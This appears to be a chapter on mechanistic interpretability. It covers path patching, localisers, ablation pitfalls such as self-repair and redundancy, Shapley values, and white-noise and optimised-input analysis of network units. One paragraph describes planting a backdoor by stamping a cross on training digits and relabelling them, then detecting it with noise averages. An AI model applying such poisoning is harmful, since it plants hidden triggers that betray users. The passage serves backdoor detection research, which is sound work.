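A component may affect the output by several routes, which path patching can separate. In the half adder, the gate that computes N feeds the carry gate and two of the sum digit's gates. When A and B are both 1, N is 0, the sum digit is 0 and the carry is 1. An engineer can keep both inputs at 1 but replace N with 1, its value when only A is 1. If all three gates receive the replacement, the sum digit changes to 1 and the carry to 0. If only the carry gate receives it, the carry still changes to 0, but the sum digit stays at 0.

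The same experiment is possible in a transformer because each component's input is a sum of the outputs of earlier components. To patch the path from component u to component v, a researcher replaces a single term in that sum:

new input to v = old input to v − (output of u on this prompt) + (output of u on the other prompt)

The other components still receive u's original output, but changes may reach them through v. If u is a head that copies the country to "is", this can show which later components use the copy.

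Hanna and colleagues use the same kind of replacement to test whether whole circuits are sufficient. They leave the connections inside a proposed circuit unchanged and replace the values on all other connections with values from an alternative prompt. For ten tasks in five language models, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the performance. Matching a verb to its subject needed 0.71% of the connections on average, while remembering the colours of objects needed 3.00%.

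### A language network in language models

Patching starts with a particular pair of inputs, whereas a functional localiser starts with two classes of input and picks the parts of the neural network that respond more to one class than to the other. Researchers borrowed this method from human brain imaging. To find the brain's language network, neuroscientists scan people while they read sentences and lists of invented words, then pick the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences.

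AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave language models the same materials, 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 lists of 12 invented words. Their units were the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position has 131,072 of them. For each unit, the researchers calculated

t = (mean for sentences − mean for invented words) / standard error of the difference

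and selected the units with the highest t. They ablated between 0.125% and 1% of all units in ten models, and then tested the models on three collections of language tasks, mostly about grammar. As a control, they ablated equally many units chosen at random from the rest, and averaged over three random choices. The average scores across the ten models were:

| Share of units ablated | Language-selective units | Random units |
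|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

At 1%, the ablation effect was 28.5 points for the selected units and 2.4 for the random ones. The damage was also obvious in the models' writing. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B produced little but the word "fool" after the selected units were ablated, but still gave the usual ending about the lazy dog after a random lesion.

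AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried other localisers from neuroscience. One compared hard and easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. In the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ablating the selected units lowered the score on mathematics questions from 48.8 to 39.8, but the control, ablating random units, lowered it to 39.4, so the drop was not evidence that the selected units were specialised for reasoning. Only three of ten models showed signs of a specialised reasoning network, and only four showed signs of one for theory of mind, which means reasoning about what other people believe.

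Hanna and colleagues doubt that even the language result shows a language network. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and storing their values slightly less precisely is enough to severely degrade a model's performance. A localiser that compares activations may pick these units, and setting them to zero would then do great damage whatever their function, as with unit *a* in the example above. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random sample will contain few such units. However, dividing by the standard error means that a large activation alone does not give a high t. Mean-ablating the same units would help test this explanation, as would ablating a control group with equally large activations.

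The choice of control also matters in later work. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used theory-of-mind localisers to select units in 20 language models, then compared the effects of ablating those units with the effects of ablating the least active ones. It concluded that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (working out what a speaker means) share some units. But the least active units are a lenient control, at least for zero ablation, because setting a nearly inactive unit to zero changes little.

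### Double dissociations in language models

The original language localiser did not produce a double dissociation. People with brain damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. But AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their lesioned models could no longer understand the questions, and so could not do any task given in words.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, came much closer to one. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. For every task they wrote pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of units that mattered most. They then ablated the units for one task while the model did another, replacing each activation with its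 value on the other prompt of the pair. The average losses of accuracy in six models were:

| Domain of the ablated units | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing a domain's units also hurt performance on that domain's tasks far more than removing other domains' units did. Han and colleagues tested all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, so the pattern is unlikely to be just the extremes of a normal distribution. They report similar results with mean and zero ablation. Shared vocabulary does not seem to explain the pattern either, because GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

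Much of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from how the units were chosen. Both prompts in a pair such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" require the model to recognise English words. Attribution patching skips units that do this equally for both prompts and selects those that distinguish plural from singular. After lesions to such units, Han and colleagues' models made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. The earlier study's localiser compared activity on sentences with activity on invented words, so it could also select units that a model needs to understand any text.

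Hanna and colleagues had found less separation in 2025. Their circuits for any two grammar or vocabulary tasks overlapped by a median of 15%, compared with 11% between those tasks and tasks that needed reasoning or knowledge. But a circuit for one grammar or vocabulary task did other such tasks better than it did the reasoning and knowledge tasks, which suggests that grammar and vocabulary tasks share some mechanism. Their models were smaller, with 2 to 8 billion parameters compared with 24 to 123 billion. Hanna and colleagues also treated all the units in a layer as a single component, so two tasks that used different units in that layer could appear to share it.

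Other evidence is mixed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) lesioned language models to imitate different forms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The lesions produced distinct deficits, such as a loss of grammatical fluency, but these were highly entangled. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models for separate Chinese and English units. Ablating the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English units reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five.

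A looser test, which adds the two differences together, was positive in all 17 models, but a strong effect for Chinese alone can make the sum positive. When the researchers measured the importance of units in another way, most models still had some language-specific units, but which language those units were specific to, and how specific they were, changed with the measure.

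## Why can removing a component mislead, and what corrects it?

Ablating a component may have no effect even though the component contributes to the task, because a substitute takes over or later components make up for the loss. The effect can also be large when the component doesn't do the task itself, because removing it may disrupt other parts that could have worked without it. Neuroscientists have run into these problems in animals, and interpretability researchers have in language models. Engineers who test chips have the most exact account of the simplest case, in which a part is broken but the fault goes unnoticed.

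### Faults that no test can find

A chip factory has to find faulty chips without inspecting every transistor. Engineers therefore suppose that one wire is stuck at 0 or 1, whatever the gate driving it computes, and look for inputs that would reveal the fault. According to *On Verifying Designs With Incomplete Specification* (2020), a stuck-at fault does not simulate an actual defect in current technology. Engineers keep the model because tests that detect stuck-at faults are good at probing a circuit's unusual cases. Jonas and Kording's lesions resembled stuck-at faults in that they forced one transistor at a time to stay on.

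*DeepTPI* (2022) gives two conditions for detecting such a fault. Some input must activate it, by giving the wire a different value from the one it is stuck at, and the difference must reach an output. Some faults can never meet both conditions. Take a circuit that computes

y = a OR (a AND b)

and suppose that the AND gate's output is stuck at 0.

| a | b | a AND b | y, intact | y, AND gate stuck at 0 |
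|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last row activates the fault, because the gate outputs 0 in the other rows even without it. But in that row *a* is 1, so the OR gate outputs 1 whatever the AND gate does. Detecting the fault would require *a* to be 1 to activate it and 0 for its effect to reach y. *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* (2015) describes a program that finds undetectable faults by looking for such contradictions. Engineers call a circuit with an undetectable fault redundant, and they could delete this AND gate without changing y.

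The AND gate can still act as a partial backup, though. If the wire that carries *a* directly to the OR gate breaks and sticks at 0, the circuit computes *a* AND *b*, which is correct for three of the four inputs. Without the AND gate, it would be correct for only two. Lesioning one part at a time therefore cannot distinguish a backup from a part that never matters, because removing either one alone has no effect.

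The same two conditions apply to ablation. Researchers will see no effect from ablating a head if its activation on their test prompts hardly differs from its replacement, or if another head does the same work. They seem to have worked this out independently of stuck-at fault testing in chips, since in the interpretability papers discussed below they compare ablation to neuroscience, take their notation from the study of causation, or invent their own OR circuits.

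### Spare copies

*Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) shows that one hemisphere of the mouse brain can restore a plan lost in the other. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. The researchers briefly silenced this area using optogenetics, which controls neurons with light. When they silenced one hemisphere, the predictive activity quickly returned. When they silenced both, it did not, so a hemisphere silenced alone must have recovered the plan from the other. After the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, each could still hold a plan without the other. An experimenter who silenced only one hemisphere might have concluded that the premotor cortex was not needed to hold the plan.

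Primates have a similar arrangement for rapid eye movements. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, reports that destroying either one alone causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

In language models, the clearest cases involve induction heads, which are attention heads that help continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and tested the models on repeated random sequences. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their ability to continue the sequences, with the two smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating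 the whole community of heads that included the top five removed 97.1% of this ability, while ablating the same number of heads outside the community removed 2.9%. But the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so this result does little to identify which of them are responsible for the ability.

Redundancy can also come and go during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) ablated two heads that help Pythia-14M, a very small model, use context to interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating one particular head did nearly as much damage as ablating both. A researcher who studied only the finished model would not have seen that the other head had once been important.

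### Compensation by later components

Some components seem to take on a function only after other components are ablated. The best-known examples are in a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, and described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The task is to continue a text in which one of two names appears twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Researchers still use this task as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

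Wang and colleagues traced the answer back from the output with path patching and found a circuit of 26 heads, which mainly works as follows:

1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", detect that this name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they make later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name movers, at the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

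Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each activation with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. The difference between the two names' logits fell by only 5% because other heads were now producing the answer. They called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. The other four varied more, and two of them copied both names equally.

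Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2, but it can't be the whole explanation. In their main examples, when McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer while the model recalled a fact, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer lowered it less. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but they note that the replacement in their model was only partial.

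Researchers noticed the effect because two measures of a component's importance disagreed. The final residual stream is the sum of every component's output, so they could calculate a component's direct effect, which is the amount it adds directly to the logit of the correct word. Ablating the component should lower the logit by exactly that amount if no later component uses its output, and by more if later components depend on it. In most layers and for most prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect.

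Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this discrepancy into a measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several families of models and tested the models on ordinary text instead of one task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

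Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step that has no particular role in any task. Before it calculates the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's overall size. The output of a helpful head often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head makes the stream smaller. S then falls to a lower value, S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

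change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect of 0.5 disappears, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so self-repair is 0.19 even though no other component has changed its output.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a single explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely to exist. Suppose that a component adds 1 to the correct logit, and a later component always subtracts 0.3 times whatever the first one adds. Together they add 0.7, so ablating the first component lowers the logit by 0.7 instead of 1. This looks like a repair of 0.3, but the later component still follows the same rule. Ahmad and colleagues call this kind of later component a counterweight.

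Ordinary ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a component that switches on in an emergency, because it tests only one size of change. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by degrees. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two units in each that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. The researchers set the units to values on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on the partner statement, and 0 is halfway between them. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. A component that switches on only when the signal is lost would contribute a constant amount until λ fell far enough, and then more. A counterweight's contribution should follow a straight line instead:

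contribution = c + γλ

where c is a constant and γ is negative. Of the 81 later components that they tested, 68 fitted a straight line, and 52 of those were counterweights. Seven of the ten heads that they could test in Wang and colleagues' circuit also fitted, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is already present in the intact model. It is less clear that all of it is, since the four larger models did only one task, and the researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. Heads that had been suppressing the copied word almost stopped doing so, as expected of counterweights, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections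 from the removed heads to the backup heads did not produce this increase, so the loss must have affected the backup heads by another route.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ablation effect of 0.7 correctly measures how much worse the network gets without the component, but understates what the component was contributing, which was 1.

The weights of these networks stayed the same throughout, but brains can also compensate by changing. *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* describes repeatedly suppressing an area in one hemisphere that helps to move the eyes towards the opposite side. The movement was impaired on the first day but much less so after several days. By then, neurons in the other hemisphere had changed which movements they responded to, and suppressing both sides removed the recovered ability. An experimenter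 who tested only after several days would have underestimated the area's original role.

### Damage that spreads

A large effect can also mislead. Zebra finch song depends on HVC, a brain area thought to generate the song's timing. Another area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, silenced Nif in five birds with a drug. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like the babbling of young finches, or of adults without HVC. Injections slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the drug had not simply leaked into HVC.

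Five birds sang much as before two days after the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, despite this apparently strong evidence that Nif produces part of the song. The birds had not sung in between, so practice could not explain the recovery.

To find out what had happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds' first songs were partly degraded, but their singing was back to normal by the second day. The disturbance in HVC was also greater in birds that had lost more of Nif. HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif but needed time to adjust to the loss of input. Rats showed the same mismatch between temporary silencing and permanent loss. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted a learned sequence of lever presses, but rats that had permanently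 lost the area could still perform the sequence when tested five to ten days later.

Even full recovery of a behavior doesn't prove that the brain is working as it did before. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The birds' song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original, but some HVC activity remained abnormal.

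A neural network with fixed weights cannot recover in this way, so a researcher sees only the immediate damage. Nif resembles unit *a* in the earlier example, which had a constant activation of 10 that the rest of the network depended on. In a network, mean ablation is the equivalent of waiting for the finch to recover, because it keeps that constant in place. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for this reason, after finding that zero ablation gave noisy results.

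*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that adding or removing activity may force a brain into a state that does not occur naturally. In a network, Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how far outside the normal range an ablation lands. Replacing a unit's activation with the value v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is the activation on the partner statement minus the activation on the original one. Suppose that a unit's activation is 12 on a true statement and 10 on its false partner. Then m is 11 and Δ is −2, so setting the unit to zero on the true statement gives λ = −11. Zero looks like the absence of a signal, but to later layers it is the signal for "false", eleven times as strong as usual. To remove the signal, the researcher should set the unit to 11. The unit's mean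 over many statements will often be near the midpoint, but it can still be far off on this scale for a pair whose two activations are close together.

Zero ablation can reverse a component's apparent role. Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-160M whose zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. The head was in the last layer, so only the final normalisation could have caused the increase.

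Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare these results with the finch experiments and argue that in both cases an intervention shows that a component is causally relevant without showing what it does. They advise researchers to state which operation they think the component performs, then predict which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same. In the HVC recordings, for example, normal singing activity returned without Nif, which should not have happened if Nif had been supplying part of the song.

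### Removing several components at once

Researchers can find a spare by removing it together with the component it replaces, but they often don't know which components go together. Wang and colleagues imagined a model in which two identical circuits feed an OR gate. Either circuit alone does the task perfectly, so a researcher who finds one may think the explanation is complete. To detect such omissions, they proposed removing the same set of components from both the candidate circuit and the whole model. If the circuit leaves out a spare, the model will do better than the circuit after some of these removals.

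They applied this test to their own circuit. When they removed randomly chosen sets of components, or a whole class of heads such as the name movers, the circuit and the model gave similar results. They then built up sets one component at a time, always adding the one that most widened the gap between the circuit and the model. Removing the sets they found this way left gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's 26 heads alone had reproduced 87% of that original difference, so good performance was not enough to show that the circuit was complete.

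Another approach gives each component one score based on what it contributes alongside many different combinations of the others. This is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine starting with every component disabled and restoring them one at a time in some order. Each component receives credit for the improvement when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

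φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Sᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders in which the n components can be restored, Sᵢ is the set restored before component i, and v(S) is the performance when only the components in S work.

Suppose a network has two components and scores 1 with either or both of them, but 0 with neither. Ablating one alone has no effect on the score. But if both are ablated and then restored one at a time, the first restored raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each component comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution, or Shapley value, is one half.

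Two components that can do the task only together also have a Shapley value of one half each, because whichever is restored second gets all the credit. Researchers can distinguish this case from redundancy by calculating the interaction, which is the pair's contribution minus what each component contributes when the other is disabled. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either component suffices and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if both are necessary.

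| | Either suffices | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

The Shapley value also gives credit for work that a component would do only if others failed. In the circuit y = a OR (a AND b), if v is the percentage of inputs that give a correct output, restoring the AND gate adds 25 points if the direct wire is still missing and none if the wire is already back. The gate's Shapley value is therefore 12.5 points, although deleting it from the intact circuit has no effect. This credit is reasonable when looking for backup components, but not when looking for what the intact circuit needs.

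Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues applied Shapley values to lesions in 2004 and introduced a version for larger networks in 2006. The main difficulty is the number of possible combinations of lesions, which is 2ⁿ for n components. That is 524,288 for 19 components and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore usually test a random sample of the orders in which components can be removed. The sample can estimate an average well but may miss an unusual combination, as the random sets did in Wang and colleagues' test.

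Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared Shapley values with single lesions. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played the video game Space Invaders. The network played weakly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. They lesioned every neuron and every connection individually. For the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 orders, which gave about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

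In the single lesions, paradoxically, removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important and traced its importance to this self-connection. It also gave a negative value to the connection into neuron 0 from an input neuron labelled −4, meaning that the network did better on average without that connection.

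The two connections had opposite effects on neuron 0, which represented the choice to do nothing. Input −4 excited the neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibited it. When the researchers cut only the inhibitory connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the player stood still too often. When they also cut the connection from input −4, the neuron was no longer overexcited and the score recovered. Neuroscientists call a similar reversal in cats the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly undoes the harm from the first.

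Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between neurons' activity. Lesions that changed the correlations more tended to lower the score more, and this agreement made single lesions look more reliable than they were. The changes in correlations were unrelated to the Shapley values. Both measures were based on the same single lesions, and neither revealed the importance of neuron 0.

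Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give a biased ranking. That conclusion assumes that a component's importance should include what it does when other parts are missing. The single lesion correctly showed that the intact network could do without neuron 0, but it could not show why cutting one of the neuron's connections was so harmful. Shapley values alone could not explain this either, because they measure how much a component contributes, not what it computes. They did show the researchers where to look, but to explain the paradox, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to record the neurons' activity as the network played its game. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, including Kording, 2024) extended the approach to contributions that change over time.

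## How do researchers find out what a component responds to?

To learn what a component computes, researchers have to record its activation on many inputs, and their choice of inputs can change the answer. They cannot try every possible input, since even a 28 × 28 greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms. Instead, they design inputs to test an idea, generate random noise, search a dataset for examples that excite the component, or have a computer adjust an input until the component responds strongly. Neuroscientists also use all of these methods on brains.

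### Designed stimuli

In the late 1950s, the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while projecting spots onto a screen. The spots had little effect, but one neuron fired vigorously when the researchers slid a glass slide into the projector, because the slide's edge cast a faint moving shadow. They then tested lines at different angles and found that many neurons respond strongly to lines near one angle and hardly at all to lines at right angles to it. They also distinguished simple cells, which respond to a line only in a particular place, from complex cells, which respond to it anywhere in a small region.

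This research influenced the design of artificial networks. Yang and Wang link it to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every place in an image. Researchers later borrowed the experiments as well. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, studied units in AlexNet, an image classifier, as a physiologist would study neurons. They used 362 simple shapes from an earlier experiment that had recorded from monkeys' V4, an area in the middle of the visual system.

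Many V4 neurons respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on a shape's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. A standard model describes this by multiplying two bell-shaped tuning curves:

response ∝ exp(−(c − c₀)² / 2s²) × exp(−(a − a₀)² / 2t²)

Here c is the curvature of a part of the outline and a is its direction from the centre of the shape. The preferred values are c₀ and a₀, and s and t set how far c and a can differ from them before the response fades. For unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer, the best fit was a sharp point at 135° (the upper left), with t at about 23°. Turning the point by 23° would lower the predicted response to 61% of its peak. The model's predictions correlated with the unit's real responses at nearly 0.8, close to the best results for V4 neurons.

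When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, unit 113 still responded strongly, but to largely different shapes. They then searched 50,000 photographs and found that it responded most to lines at one angle. Shapes with a long point at the upper left contain such lines, so the model had predicted the responses well even though the unit was not detecting points. The researchers could not have discovered this from the centred shapes alone, because the lines and the points occurred together.

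Other units passed both tests. One in the fifth layer responded to shapes with a point at the top and, among photographs, to wolves' ears and steeples. Training helped produce this tuning, since far fewer units fitted the model in a copy of the network with random weights. But in the final layer, the best photograph excited the units most like V4 neurons over eight times as strongly as the best shape did, so the shapes captured only part of what drove those units. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) made a similar comparison in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, using shapes from research on the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that helps to recognise objects.

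### Random noise

Noise is useful when a researcher has no idea what a component responds to. The researcher presents many random images and averages them, giving more weight to those that produced a stronger response. Any pattern that excites the component should show up in the average.

For a simple unit, it is possible to prove what the average will be. Let x be the list of pixel values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This is Gaussian white noise. The unit computes a weighted sum u = w·x and responds with f(u). Each image can be split into a multiple of w and a remainder r at right angles to w:

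x = (u / |w|²) w + r

where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. In Gaussian white noise, r is independent of u and averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the average of x f(u). Writing E for the average over all images, this leaves

E[x f(u)] = (E[u f(u)] / |w|²) w

The weighted average is therefore a multiple of w, and the remaining task is to find the multiple. Since u is normally distributed with variance |w|², its probability density p has the slope p′(u) = −u p(u) / |w|². If f doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts gives

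E[u f(u)] = −|w|² ∫ f(u) p′(u) du = |w|² ∫ f′(u) p(u) du = |w|² E[f′(u)]

and therefore

E[x f(u)] = E[f′(u)] w

The average product of the image and the response equals the unit's weights times the average slope of f. A ReLU with zero bias has a slope of 1 when u is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each happens half the time, so the average is w/2. If the weights are 3 and −1, the researcher gets 1.5 and −0.5. A negative bias makes the unit respond less often, so the average slope is smaller and the researcher needs more images to estimate the weights. If u has to exceed two standard deviations before the unit responds, the average slope is about 0.023.

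The method fails completely if f is even, meaning that f(−u) = f(u), as with u². The slopes at u and −u then cancel, so the average slope is zero, however strongly the unit responds. The half adder's sum digit is uncorrelated with either input for the same reason. If the inputs are written as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the digit stays the same when their total changes sign.

This result comes from signal engineering. Bussgang (1952), in *Crosscorrelation Functions of Amplitude-Distorted Gaussian Signals*, showed that when one of two Gaussian signals passes through a distorting device, such as an overloaded amplifier, the correlation between them is multiplied by the same constant at every delay. The constant is 1/2 for a rectifier that blocks negative values, as a ReLU does, and 0 for one that makes negative values positive. Bussgang suggested that an instrument for measuring correlations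 could clip one signal to two levels, so that it would only have to switch the other signal instead of continuously multiplying the two.

In 1958, the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a more general theory that describes a nonlinear system by its responses to white noise. Its applications have mostly been in biology. To study a neuron, researchers often use the spike-triggered average, which is the average of the images that came just before its spikes:

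spike-triggered average = Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the number of spikes after image xᵢ. Dividing by the number of spikes loses the overall size of w but keeps its direction. Neuroscientists have used this method to map what excites cells in the retina and simple cells in the visual cortex.

Complex cells are harder to map because they respond about equally to a light line on a dark background and a dark line on a light one, so f is nearly even. Researchers therefore measure the spread of the images that excite the cell instead of their average. If f(u) = u², w has length 1, and each image is weighted by the response, the variance along w is E[u⁴] / E[u²] = 3, while in every perpendicular direction it is still 1. The variance therefore identifies w except for its sign. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) applied this method, called spike-triggered covariance, to artificial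 cells in a model of the visual cortex. After 500,000 random images, each cell showed several exciting and suppressing patterns, as complex cells in animals do.

Borji and Lin (2019) explicitly borrowed the approach from neuroscience in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*. They gave a million noise images to a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 looked like those digits. Borji and Lin also averaged noise according to individual units' responses and found edges at various angles in the early layers, which matched the units' learned weights.

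A recognisable average can be less informative than an unrecognisable one. Borji and Lin used the averages as templates, giving each test digit the label of the template it matched best. The network's templates were right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Templates from logistic regression, a simpler classifier, looked nothing like digits but were right 47.6% of the time. The derivation makes this less surprising, because logistic regression depends on one weighted sum per digit, whereas the network combines many in several layers.

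The method was useful for finding sabotage. Borji and Lin added a small cross to half of the zeros in the training data and labelled them as ones. The trained network performed nearly perfectly on normal digits, but the average of the noise images it classified as ones had a strong mark where the cross had been. Noise worked much less well for a large network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The network assigned none of a million noise images to 564 of the categories. Borji and Lin needed fewer images when they added faint traces of real images to the noise, but the result then depended partly on which traces they added.

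### Examples from a dataset

Real examples avoid this problem because they contain the kinds of thing that a network has learned to recognise. Researchers usually run a large dataset through the network and look at the examples that activate a component most strongly. Pospisil and colleagues used this method to find that unit 113 in AlexNet responded most strongly to lines.

The selection still depends on what the dataset contains. Unit 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 responds to curves at a particular angle, but many of the photographs that excite it most are of clocks. Someone who looked only at those photographs might conclude it detects clocks. If nine in ten of the clearest curves in a dataset belong to clocks, clocks will dominate the top examples even if the unit responds equally to any curve.

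Top examples can also hide a component's weaker responses. If a polysemantic unit reaches an activation of 10 for cats and 6 for cars, its hundred highest activations may all come from cats. Researchers can reduce this risk by sampling examples from the whole range of activations. They can also find which part of an image matters by using attribution, which splits a unit's activation into contributions from its inputs. A unit adds up its weighted inputs before applying f, so each input's contribution to that sum is its value times its weight. For the supposed clock detector, attribution picks out the rim of the clock.

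Real examples can also correct a mistaken interpretation. A unit in the next layer of InceptionV1 seems to detect upward curves, but it also responds to curves at two other orientations. Photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is probably better described as a detector of tilted circles.

### Optimised inputs

Researchers can also create a new input by adjusting random noise step by step, one of the advantages on Olah's list. Each step changes the image x in the direction that most increases the component's activation a:

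Δx = η ∂a/∂x

This resembles the rule for training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights. For a unit whose response f(u) rises with u, each step moves the image in the direction of w. If the image's overall contrast is limited, the result is proportional to w, as it is with noise. If f(u) is u², noise gives an average of zero, but optimisation ends at w or −w, depending on the starting image. A single run therefore finds only one of the two.

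An image optimised to excite a unit can help distinguish what causes the unit's response from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds only to the curve in a picture of a clock, drawing the rest of the clock would not strengthen the response. But the optimised image may look nothing like the network's usual inputs, and what excites the unit most may not be typical of what it responds to.

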